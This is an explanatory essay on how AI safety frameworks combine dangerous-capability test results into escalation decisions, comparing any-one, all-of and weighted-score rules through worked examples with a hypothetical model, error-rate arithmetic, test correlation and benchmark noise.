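# Any-one triggers, all-of triggers and weighted scores for escalating AI safety obligations

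## Three ways to combine warning signs, and the two errors they make

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Many of them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links levels of AI capability or risk to safeguards. These safeguards range from filtering the model's answers, to better protecting its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy), to halting release or development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards.

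A framework usually relies on several tests, and their results often disagree. Someone must decide whether one alarm is enough, all the tests must agree, or the results should be added into a score. This combining rule affects how often a developer takes on strict duties needlessly and how often those duties come too late.

### One model under several rules

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and worries that it could help untrained people make a biological weapon. The developer sets an alarm threshold for each of three tests, then runs the tests and scores each from 0 to 100.

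| Test | Heron's score | Alarm line |
|---|---|---|
| Written quiz on fixing failed laboratory experiments | 72 | 60 |
| Trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work with Heron's help | 35 | 50 |
| Experts' rating of Heron's help in planning an attack | 40 | 50 |

Under an any-one trigger, the stricter duty applies as soon as any listed condition holds. Heron crossed the threshold on the quiz, so its developer must add safeguards. Under an all-of trigger, the duty applies only when every listed condition holds. Heron does not meet them all, so the duty does not apply. A weighted score multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a cut-off. If the developer gives the quiz a weight of 0.2, the novice trial 0.5 and the expert rating 0.3, Heron's sum is 14.4 + 17.5 + 12, or 43.9. With a cut-off of 50, the duty does not apply.

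Logicians call the any-one trigger a disjunction, or OR rule, and the all-of trigger a conjunction, or AND rule. Doctors call them "believe the positive" and "believe the negative", according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024).

The any-one and all-of triggers are the two extremes of k-of-n rules, which fire when at least k of n conditions hold. Setting k to 1 gives the any-one trigger, and setting it to n gives the all-of trigger. A two-of-three rule, which falls between them, would not fire for Heron. Engineers use k-of-n rules when a central computer must combine yes-or-no reports from many unreliable sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists AND, OR, majority voting and k-out-of-n among the standard methods.

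The weighted score uses how far each result lies from its alarm line, so it is not simply a compromise between strict and lax triggers. A second model that scores 59, 49 and 49 reaches none of the three lines, so even the any-one trigger would not impose the duty, but its weighted sum is 51 and the duty applies. A high result can also fail to trigger the duty. If Heron had scored a perfect 100 on the quiz, its sum would have risen only to 49.5, too low for the duty to apply, because weak results elsewhere offset the strong one. Changing the weights can also change the outcome. With half the weight on the quiz and a quarter on each other test, Heron's actual results add up to 54.75, and the duty applies.

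Rule-writers often guard against such offsetting with an override or cap, which lets a single finding set or limit the outcome regardless of the weighted score. Heron's developer could add that a quiz score above 95 always triggers the duty. A nested rule combines the other kinds of rule, as in "either the novice trial, or both the quiz and the expert rating". Heron would not trigger that rule either, since it passed only the quiz.

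### What counts as an error

A false alarm occurs when the stricter duty applies to a developer but the danger it guards against is absent. A miss occurs when the danger is present but the duty does not apply. Two proportions measure how well a test or a whole rule avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of harmless models that do not. Requiring more alarms before the duty applies generally raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

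Requiring more than one warning sign can miss many real cases. In *Combination of Individual Tests to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Chlamydia trachomatis Detection*, researchers compared combinations of chlamydia tests against a laboratory method that they took as the truth. When they required at least two positive tests, specificity ranged from 92.7% to 100% across combinations, but sensitivity ranged from 11.1% to 55.6%, so even the most sensitive combination missed more than four in ten infections.

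Those researchers had a trusted reference to check against, but nobody has one for dangerous AI capabilities unless a disaster reveals them. People therefore have to estimate an AI test's sensitivity largely by judgement.

The base rate, the share of cases in which the danger is present, also matters. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a rule with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 9 dangerous models and raises 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. If 500 of the models were dangerous, nine alarms in ten would be correct. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* concludes that in medicine, adding tests under an AND rule is attractive where disease is rare, and adding them under an OR rule is attractive where it is common, subject in both cases to what the tests cost. This is hard to apply to AI because the base rate is unknown.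 It will probably also rise as models improve, so an all-of trigger that suits one generation of models may be too lax for the next.

How much harm each error does depends on the duty. If the duty is to delay a release, a false alarm costs the developer revenue and deprives users of a useful product, while a miss exposes them to a dangerous model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had fallen short on safety. It is hard to establish afterwards whether a decision like that was a false alarm, because no one can observe what the model would have done if released.

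A needless security upgrade wastes money and slows staff, but the next model may well need the same protection. Missing a needed upgrade leaves the weights open to theft, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Timing also matters, because an alarm that comes after the theft is effectively a miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that severe risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before deployment.

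The most serious misses are those that allow a catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the threshold that lawmakers in California and New York set for catastrophic risk, which is a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, and the duty would prevent the harm, imposing the duty is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1%.

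Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* makes a version of this argument, saying that developers may prefer to examine too many models closely because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running more tests. This is persuasive when an alarm leads to one more test, but less so when it leads to a cancelled product. A sensible policy might therefore use an any-one trigger for extra testing and a more demanding rule for a halt. People will also weigh the two errors differently. In discussing rules for choosing which developers outside auditors should examine, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some parties will more readily accept burdensome audits of harmless systems, while others will more readily accept weak scrutiny of dangerous ones.

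### Three layers at which rules combine

So far, the three tests have represented the danger itself. A real policy combines conditions at three separate layers, and each layer can use a different rule.

The first step is to define the danger. California and New York set their thresholds for catastrophe with an OR, so either deaths and injuries or damage can meet them. Many dangers have an AND structure because an attacker must complete every step. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as an AND with an OR inside it. All the required phases must succeed, but the attacker can complete the first, getting into the network, through either a deceptive email or a software flaw.

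A developer cannot ask a model to help build a real weapon, so it tests the model on substitute tasks. Carnegie Endowment (2024) separates the "tripwire" capability that a policy is concerned with from the tests used to detect it, and judges that most current tests use tasks much easier than those a catastrophe would require.

Developers combine these substitutes in different ways. Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which evaluators first compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe. If that does not settle the question, they test for "bottlenecks", skills that an attacker must have and usually lacks, such as laboratory technique. If no bottleneck remains, they may simulate the threat from end to end. A reassuring result at any stage can end the inquiry, so the sequence is in effect an all-of trigger, with stricter duties applying only if every stage fails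 to reassure. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that when medical tests are sequenced this way, a false negative on a poor first test keeps the patient from reaching a good second one. Evaluators also use scores at this layer. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security firm Irregular, describes a method in which they group tests by difficulty, run each several times and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each level.

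Defining a danger as a combination of skills does not justify an all-of trigger for the tests of those skills. If an attack needs four skills, a model that truly lacks one cannot supply the whole attack, but failing one of the four tests is only evidence that the skill is missing. The evaluators may have prompted the model badly or picked the wrong bottleneck. An attacker may also get the missing skill from a second model, a possibility that Frontier Model Forum raises.

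The people who make the final decision also combine opinions. Suppose Heron's developer uses an any-one trigger for tests, but adds safeguards only if both the head of safety and the chief executive accept that the alarm is genuine. This puts an all-of trigger on top of the any-one trigger, so either person can prevent the escalation. A reader who saw only the list of tests would think the policy much stricter than it is. If either person could order the safeguards alone, the decision would also follow an any-one trigger.

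### Who must prove what

How a rule treats unclear evidence can matter more than whether it combines warning signs with OR or AND. A rule-in standard applies stronger safeguards only once the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, while a rule-out standard applies them unless the evidence shows that it has not. When the evidence is unclear, the stronger safeguards therefore apply only under the rule-out standard.

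A test can rule a capability out without being able to rule it in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science students without specialist training score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory assistance, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and means that further testing is needed. The standard does not require any single test to establish that a model has a capability or that it lacks one.

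Each of Heron's tests could have two lines instead of one, say 60 and 90 for the quiz, 20 and 50 for the novice trial, and 30 and 50 for the expert rating. Evaluators conclude that the capability is absent if the score is below the lower line, and present if it is at or above the upper line. All three of Heron's scores (72, 35 and 40) fall in between. Under a rule-in standard, a test counts as an alarm only if its score reaches the upper line, so none of the three counts and neither an any-one trigger nor an all-of trigger fires. Under a rule-out standard, a test counts as an alarm unless its score is below the lower line, so all three count and both triggers fire. For these scores, whether either trigger fires depends only on the standard.

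Policies that use these standards are also easy to misread. An any-one trigger for imposing a duty is an all-of requirement for avoiding it, since the developer must get a reassuring result on every test. A policy that clears a model after any one reassuring test may sound cautious because it says "any one", but it has an all-of trigger, since the duty applies only if every test shows a warning sign.

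Unclear evidence is common. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. This is partly because, according to the essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a model that fails the tests is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. A rule-in standard that relied on such tests might not be met until somebody built much harder ones.

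The opposite worry is that even a model's failure on a test reassures too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Taken strictly, this means almost every capable model would trigger a rule-out standard. The two views are compatible if failing an easy test is reassuring only when the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. They also suggest that the evidence on many models will be unclear, so the outcome will depend on the standard of proof.

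### Why a framework needs a stated rule

Frameworks often leave these matters open. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers tend to judge each risk separately, and that criteria for combining several risks are "often absent or left implicit". It also says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, which amounts to asking whether the entire policy should work as an any-one trigger. The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists using different thresholds together among its open questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that even the fuller frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority.

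When frameworks were purely voluntary, a gap of this kind was mainly the developer's own problem. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with it. If such a framework lists three tests but omits how they combine, Heron's developer could claim compliance whether or not it added safeguards. Frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. An outsider who wants to know whether a revision has loosened the policy must compare the connecting words and the standard of proof as well as the thresholds.

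## The arithmetic of false alarms and misses

Suppose each of Heron's three tests flags 10% of harmless models and misses 20% of dangerous ones. These invented rates show how much the combining rule alone can change the outcome.

### When the tests err independently

Errors are independent if a false alarm on one test does not change the probability of a false alarm on another, and the same holds for misses. The probability that several tests all give false alarms, or all miss, is then the product of their individual probabilities.

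An any-one trigger does not fire on a harmless model only if none of the three tests does, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 27.1%. It misses a dangerous model only if all three tests miss it, so its miss rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

An all-of trigger gives a false alarm only if all three tests do, at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. It catches a dangerous model only if every test catches it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, so it misses 48.8%.

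A two-of-three rule gives a false alarm when two or all three tests do. Each of the three possible pairs has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% chance of giving false alarms while the third test does not, and adding the 0.1% chance that all three do gives 2.8%. By the same reasoning, the rule misses 3 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.8% = 10.4% of dangerous models. Both rates are lower than a single test's 10% and 20%. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) finds the same for majority rules over three medical tests.

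Adding tests to a list makes an any-one trigger raise more false alarms and an all-of trigger miss more dangerous models. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change to its app. At least one measure of success must improve, and every "guardrail" measure must be shown not to have got much worse. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time. Likewise, if a developer needed a reassuring result on each of ten independent tests, and each test had a 10% false-alarm rate, only 35% of its harmless models would be cleared.

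Böttcher and colleagues show that running the tests one at a time and stopping once the outcome is settled saves work without changing the error rates. On a harmless model, an all-of trigger needs 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 tests on average, because testing stops at the first test that raises no alarm. An any-one trigger needs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A weighted score usually needs all three results. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, found a similar trade-off when simulating job interviews. Three interviewers who each held a veto, and stopped at the first rejection, needed about 1.45 interviews per applicant. A panel that averaged three scores needed all three interviews, but the people it hired were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to succeed.

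A nested rule can also outperform the simple ones when the tests differ. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 ways of turning three COVID-19 antigen test results into one verdict. One of the efficient rules was "positive on the Siemens test, or on both the Abbott and the Innova tests". If each test has its median accuracy and the tests are independent, this rule catches about 85% of infections with almost no false alarms, while the Siemens test alone catches 69%.

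### When the tests err together

Heron's tests probably share causes of error. If the evaluators prompt the model badly, all three scores may come out too low. Leaked questions may inflate more than one score.

A simple way to model this is to split the error in each score into a part common to all the tests and a part of its own:

error = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two tests' errors is r. Harmless models score 0 on average, and 10% of them score above the alarm line at 1.28. Dangerous models score 2.12 on average, which leaves 20% of them below the line.

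Once the shared part is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the earlier multiplication works again. Each test's false-alarm rate at a given shared part z is 1 − Φ((1.28 − √r × z) / √(1 − r)), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. At a correlation of r = 0.5, the rate is 21% when the shared part is one standard deviation high and 0.25% when it is one standard deviation low. Applying the combining rule at each z and averaging the results over the bell curve gives the rule's overall error rates.

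| Rule | False alarms and misses, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one trigger | 27.1% and 0.8% | 22% and 5% | 10% and 20% |
| Two-of-three rule | 2.8% and 10.4% | 6.6% and 16% | 10% and 20% |
| All-of trigger | 0.1% and 48.8% | 1.6% and 39% | 10% and 20% |

At a correlation of 1, the three tests always agree, so every rule performs like a single test. As correlation rises toward 1, each rule loses its advantage over a single test. Developers usually choose an any-one trigger to avoid misses, but raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the trigger's misses by six and cuts its false alarms only from 27% to 22%.

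*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where positive dependence between tests makes the second test more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. In the Heron example at r = 0.5, a second test catches 86% of the dangerous models that the first test caught, but only 56% of those the first missed.

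For two tests, a single covariance term accounts for the dependence between them. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which assesses tests for a bowel disease in sheep, adds this term to the independent formula for the probability that both tests are positive. The probability that at least one is positive falls by the same amount. The correction therefore raises errors under one rule by as much as it lowers them under the other, and its size must be estimated from data.

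However the tests depend on each other, the any-one trigger's false alarm rate must lie between 10% and 30%, and its miss rate between 0% and 20%. The all-of trigger's false alarm rate must lie between 0% and 10%, and its miss rate between 20% and 60%. These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which Böttcher and colleagues also use. They are wide, but a developer that knows only each test's error rates cannot justify narrower ones.

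### Why more tests soon stop helping

A weighted score has the same difficulty. Suppose a developer averages n scores whose errors each have variance 1 and correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the tests' errors are independent, the error variance of the average of n tests is 1/n of a single test's, so it shrinks towards zero as tests are added. If the correlation between any two tests' errors is r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.67 for three tests and 0.55 for ten. It never falls below 0.5, because averaging cancels out the errors specific to each test but not the error they share.

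Inverting the formula gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which cannot exceed 1/r. By this measure, Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, and found they were worth 2.18 independent votes.

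*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to calculate how many correlated judgements would match a given number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, six tests match three independent ones, and sixteen match four. No number of tests with that correlation can match more than five independent ones. A developer whose tests are this correlated would gain more from adding one test of a different kind than from adding ten more of the same kind.

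A single correlation is still a simplification. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of ten AI judges did not come from one common component. If some tests share a question bank and others share a prompting method, it matters which tests a developer adds as well as how many.

### Common causes in safety engineering

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and oil platforms have long used these rules, which they call voting logic. They write them as "M out of N", so 1oo3 is an any-one trigger on three sensors and 3oo3 is an all-of trigger. They call a false alarm, which shuts down the plant for no reason, a "spurious trip", and a miss a "failure on demand".

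Their usual treatment of correlated errors is the beta factor, the fraction β of a component's failures that have a common cause and take out all the duplicates together. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for each arrangement. If each sensor trips falsely λ times a year and a repair takes D years, the false trips per year are:

- 1oo3: 3λ
- 2oo3: 6(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ
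- 3oo3: 3(1 − β)³λ³D² + βλ

If each sensor trips falsely once in ten years and takes three days to repair, a 1oo3 system trips falsely about once every three years. If failures were independent, a 2oo3 system would trip falsely once in about 2,000 years, because a second sensor would have to fail during the three days when the first was out. With a beta factor of 10%, it trips falsely about once in 96 years, and nearly all of those trips happen because one cause affects several sensors at once.

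Common causes affect misses and false alarms in opposite ways. The safety consultancy exida points out that they raise the chance of failure on demand in a 1oo2 system but lower its rate of spurious trips. In a 2oo2 system, they make spurious trips more frequent. This matches the normal model, although the beta factor treats a shared failure as total, while in the normal model it can shift every score a little. The beta factor may be the better model for a flaw such as a leaked answer key.

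Even a small β can have a large effect on Heron's tests. Suppose a tenth of each test's misses come from a cause that makes all three tests miss. An any-one trigger then misses 2% of dangerous models from that cause alone, and its total miss rate is 2.6%, more than three times the 0.8% expected if the tests were independent.

Field evidence suggests that engineers tend to guess β too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations for the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF. They proposed beta factors between 11% and 20% for various kinds of equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The equipment consisted of valves and detectors that engineers could inspect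 and test on a schedule, and there is little reason to expect better guesses about AI tests.

Ye also warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the safety system. False alarms can therefore cause misses that the rule's own error rates do not include.

### Concentrated and widespread danger

So far the any-one trigger has had many more false alarms than the all-of trigger, which makes their misses hard to compare. A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that every rule gives false alarms on 10% of harmless models, assuming independent errors.

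To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10% with three independent tests, the any-one trigger needs strict tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 3.45%, since 0.9655³ = 0.9. The all-of trigger needs lax tests, each with a rate of 46.4%, since 0.464³ = 0.1. The two-of-three rule needs a rate of 19.6% per test. An equal-weight sum of three independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of √3, so its cut-off is 1.28 × √3 = 2.22.

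The miss rates now depend on how many scores the danger raises. Each affected score rises by 2.12, as before.

| Rule, set to 10% false alarms | Danger raises all three | Raises two | Raises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.8% | 12% | 52% |
| Any-one trigger | 5.5% | 14% | 35% |
| Two-of-three rule | 3% | 16% | 68% |
| All-of trigger | 6% | 56% | 79% |

If the danger is spread across all three scores, the sum does best because it adds up three moderate rises, including those too small to cross any alarm line. If the danger is concentrated in one score, the other two mostly add noise to the sum, and the any-one trigger does better. The all-of trigger comes last in every column. Even when all three scores rise, it fails to fire if one of them falls below its alarm line by chance.

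Correlation narrows the gap between the sum and the any-one trigger. At r = 0.5, with the cut-offs adjusted to keep 10% false alarms, the sum misses 9% of widespread dangers and the any-one trigger misses 13%. If the developer wrongly assumes independence and leaves the sum's cut-off at 2.22, 18% of harmless models exceed it.

For AI, the choice depends on what the tests measure. Scores on three tests of roughly the same skill should all rise when the skill appears, which favours adding them. Tests of biological skill, hacking and autonomous research concern separate dangers, and a model could become dangerous in one area while staying weak in the others. Adding those scores would hide the high score that the developer needs to see.

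Adding irrelevant tests increases misses under either rule. If only one of twenty tests responds to the danger, and the overall false-alarm rate is again 10%, the any-one trigger misses the danger 60% of the time and the sum misses it 79% of the time.

Statisticians have studied this choice as the problem of combining p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing is wrong. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, so it is an any-one trigger. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a position on the bell curve and adds the positions, so it is an equal-weight sum. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so one very small p-value has more influence than in Stouffer's method.

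Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, prove that Stouffer's method is the most powerful when every normal score shifts by the same amount. They find Tippett's method, which uses the smallest p-value, "very difficult to justify in practice", because it is exactly optimal only under an odd condition, in which the other results are never more extreme than the strongest one. *TFisher Tests* (2018), however, treats the smallest p-value as best when very few tests carry a signal, and Fisher's method as best when nearly all do.

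The table supports using an any-one trigger for concentrated danger but doesn't show that it is optimal. If the danger raises exactly one of three scores and the developer has no idea which, the best rule adds up e^(2.12 × score) across the tests. The highest score dominates that sum, so the rule behaves much like an any-one trigger, and the trigger's simplicity is a fair reason to use it instead.

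Fisher's method falls in between, missing about 39% in the one-score case. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) found in simulations that the method has almost no power when signals are sparse and strong, but one score in three is not very sparse. Fisher's method would miss much more if the signal appeared in only one of a long list of tests.

### When the danger needs every ingredient

The comparison assumed that a harmless model has none of the skills in question. Suppose instead that an attack needs three skills and that a model with only two is harmless. With the original alarm lines, such a model falsely sets off the any-one trigger 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 96.4% of the time and the all-of trigger only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4% of the time.

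Statisticians call an any-one trigger a union-intersection test. The starting assumption is that every condition is absent, and one positive result is enough to reject it. They call an all-of trigger an intersection-union test. The starting assumption is that at least one condition is absent, and rejecting it takes a positive result on every condition. *Familial inference* (2022) traces the first test to Roy in 1953 and the second to Berger in 1982.

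Schultzberg and colleagues prove that a designer must correct for false alarms under an any-one rule and for misses under an all-of rule. With an any-one rule, every test is another chance of a false alarm, so the designer divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For three tests and a 10% overall limit, that allows 3.33% each, which is close to the exact 3.45% above and keeps the overall rate within the limit even when errors are correlated. With an all-of rule, every test is another chance of a miss, so the designer divides the permitted miss rate instead. Limiting misses to 20% overall means limiting each of three tests to 6.7%.

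The all-of rule needs no such division for false alarms, but the designer still can't relax the tests. Each test's 46.4% false-alarm rate in the fair comparison was acceptable only because all three abilities were absent. If two are plainly present, the result depends on the third test alone, and the whole rule has a false-alarm rate of 46.4%.

Drug regulators face this problem when they require two convincing trials of a new medicine. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that this two-trials rule is the mirror image of Tippett's method, with the direction of the effect reversed.

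Dividing the false-alarm rate among tests can be too strict when the tests are correlated. In simulations, *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025) set Tippett's method to a 5% false-alarm rate and found an actual rate of 2.7% at a correlation of 0.6. Its power to detect real effects fell from 100% to 75%. Part of that loss can be recovered. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) notes that methods using the tests' joint behaviour can gain power without raising the false-alarm rate. The designer must know that behaviour to use them.

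### The best weights

Equal weights suit Heron's tests only if danger raises each score by the same amount. When the tests' errors are independent and equal in size, a test's best weight is proportional to how far danger raises its score. If some tests are noisier, they should count for less, and Heard and Rubin-Delanchy give a weighted form of Stouffer's method for that case.

Correlation complicates this. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, studied groups of observers listening for a faint signal and showed that ideal performance depends on the number of observers, the correlation between their observations and the spread of their individual sensitivities. For normal scores, the general formula is

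weights = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ lists how far danger raises each score and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of variances and covariances of the errors.

Some of the best weights in a combined score can be negative. Suppose three tests have errors that correlate at 0.5, and danger raises only the first test's score. The best weights are then proportional to 3, −1 and −1. The second and third scores share some of the first score's error, so subtracting them removes part of that error. At a 10% false alarm rate, this rule misses 9% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the first test alone and 66% for an equal-weight sum.

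If danger raises all three scores, however, the same finely calculated weights miss 66%, while equal weights miss 9%. A negative weight would also let a model avoid safeguards by scoring higher on a test of dangerous ability, which few regulators would accept. Unless a developer has good data on both the errors and the danger, roughly equal weights are safer than finely calculated ones.

### How costs and base rates set the cut-off

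No error rate is best in itself. The duty is worth imposing when

odds of danger × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm

and the test results enter through the odds. Each possible number of alarms multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from a harmless one. For three alarms with independent errors, that is 51.2% / 0.1% = 512.

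| Alarms out of three | Odds multiplied by, r = 0 | Odds multiplied by, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.064 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Two | 14 | 4.5 |
| Three | 512 | 39 |

A single alarm lowers the odds of danger, because the other two tests did not raise one. Correlation between the tests makes three alarms much weaker evidence of danger, and it makes three negative results about six times weaker as evidence of safety.

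Suppose a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, the any-one trigger is the best rule when between 2.5% and 48% of models are dangerous. The two-of-three rule is best between 0.07% and 2.5%, and the all-of trigger is best below 0.07%. Above 48%, the developer should impose the duty whatever the tests show. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the any-one trigger is best between 1.4% and about 14%, and the duty should apply whatever the tests show above that.

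Böttcher and colleagues repeat the medical advice to reserve AND rules for rare diseases. That advice still holds, but when misses are this harmful, "rare" has to mean fewer than one dangerous model in a thousand. The case for an all-of trigger on a catastrophic danger is therefore weak, unless false alarms are also very harmful or the tests are much noisier than these.

Economists reached similar results for committees that approve or reject projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a simple majority is best when members make both kinds of error equally often and the costs and base rate balance out. In the experiments in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. They did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules.

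Sah and Stiglitz also prove that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the number required should grow more slowly than the committee. With tests like Heron's, independent errors, and evenly balanced costs and base rates, the best rules are two of three, three of six and five of ten. A framework that keeps adding tests to an any-one trigger without changing anything else will eventually produce too many false alarms.

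A weighted score can be adjusted more smoothly by moving its cut-off. If 1% of models are dangerous and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for the equal-weight sum is 3.18, halfway between the harmless and dangerous averages, and both error rates are about 3.3%. If only 0.1% are dangerous, the best cut-off rises to 4.27, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.7% and raises the miss rate to 11%.

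### Repeated testing

Developers retest a model as they train and update it, and each round gives an any-one trigger new chances to fire. If errors are independent from round to round, a harmless model that goes through Heron's three tests four times a year has a 1 − 0.729⁴ = 72% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The chance is 11% for the two-of-three rule and 0.4% for the all-of trigger. Rerunning identical tests on a barely changed model would add fewer false alarms, because many errors would recur.

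The developer could compensate by making each test harder to trigger. To keep the any-one trigger's false alarms to 10% for the whole year, each of the twelve test runs could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.87%. Each run would then miss 60% of dangerous models instead of 20%. A model that became dangerous would pass all three tests in the next round 22% of the time, and in both of the next two rounds about 5% of the time. The trigger would still catch most dangerous models, but it would catch some of them a quarter or two late.

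Another option is to let any alarm trigger a more thorough test, and impose the duty only if that test also flags the model. The follow-up has to be very sensitive, because if it misses a dangerous model, the duty is not imposed even when the earlier alarm was correct. If it is only as accurate as each original test, and its errors are independent of theirs, false alarms in each round fall from 27% to 2.7% but misses rise from 0.8% to 21%. A follow-up that misses only 2% of dangerous models but has a 30% false alarm rate gives 8% false alarms and 3% misses overall.

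Repeating a test can also reduce safety. If a developer may rerun a test after an alarm and keep the most reassuring result, the runs act as an all-of trigger. If each run has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, three independent attempts let it through 48.8% of the time.

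## How noisy and how correlated AI capability tests are

Heron's error rates of 10% and 20% were invented, and no published figures could replace them. But researchers have measured how much a score varies when the model stays the same, mostly on ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Their results show that chance or a choice of method could easily move a score across an alarm line.

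### Small question sets and repeated runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of chance error in benchmark scores. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier. Prediction noise occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

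HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has only 164 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, Wang calculates a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 4 percentage points. Two such models must differ by about 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Only the averaging helps when a model is compared with an alarm line, because the line is a fixed number. If Heron's quiz had 100 questions, its score of 72 would have a standard error of 4.5 points and would be clearly above the line at 60, but a score of 64 would be too close to the line to be sure.

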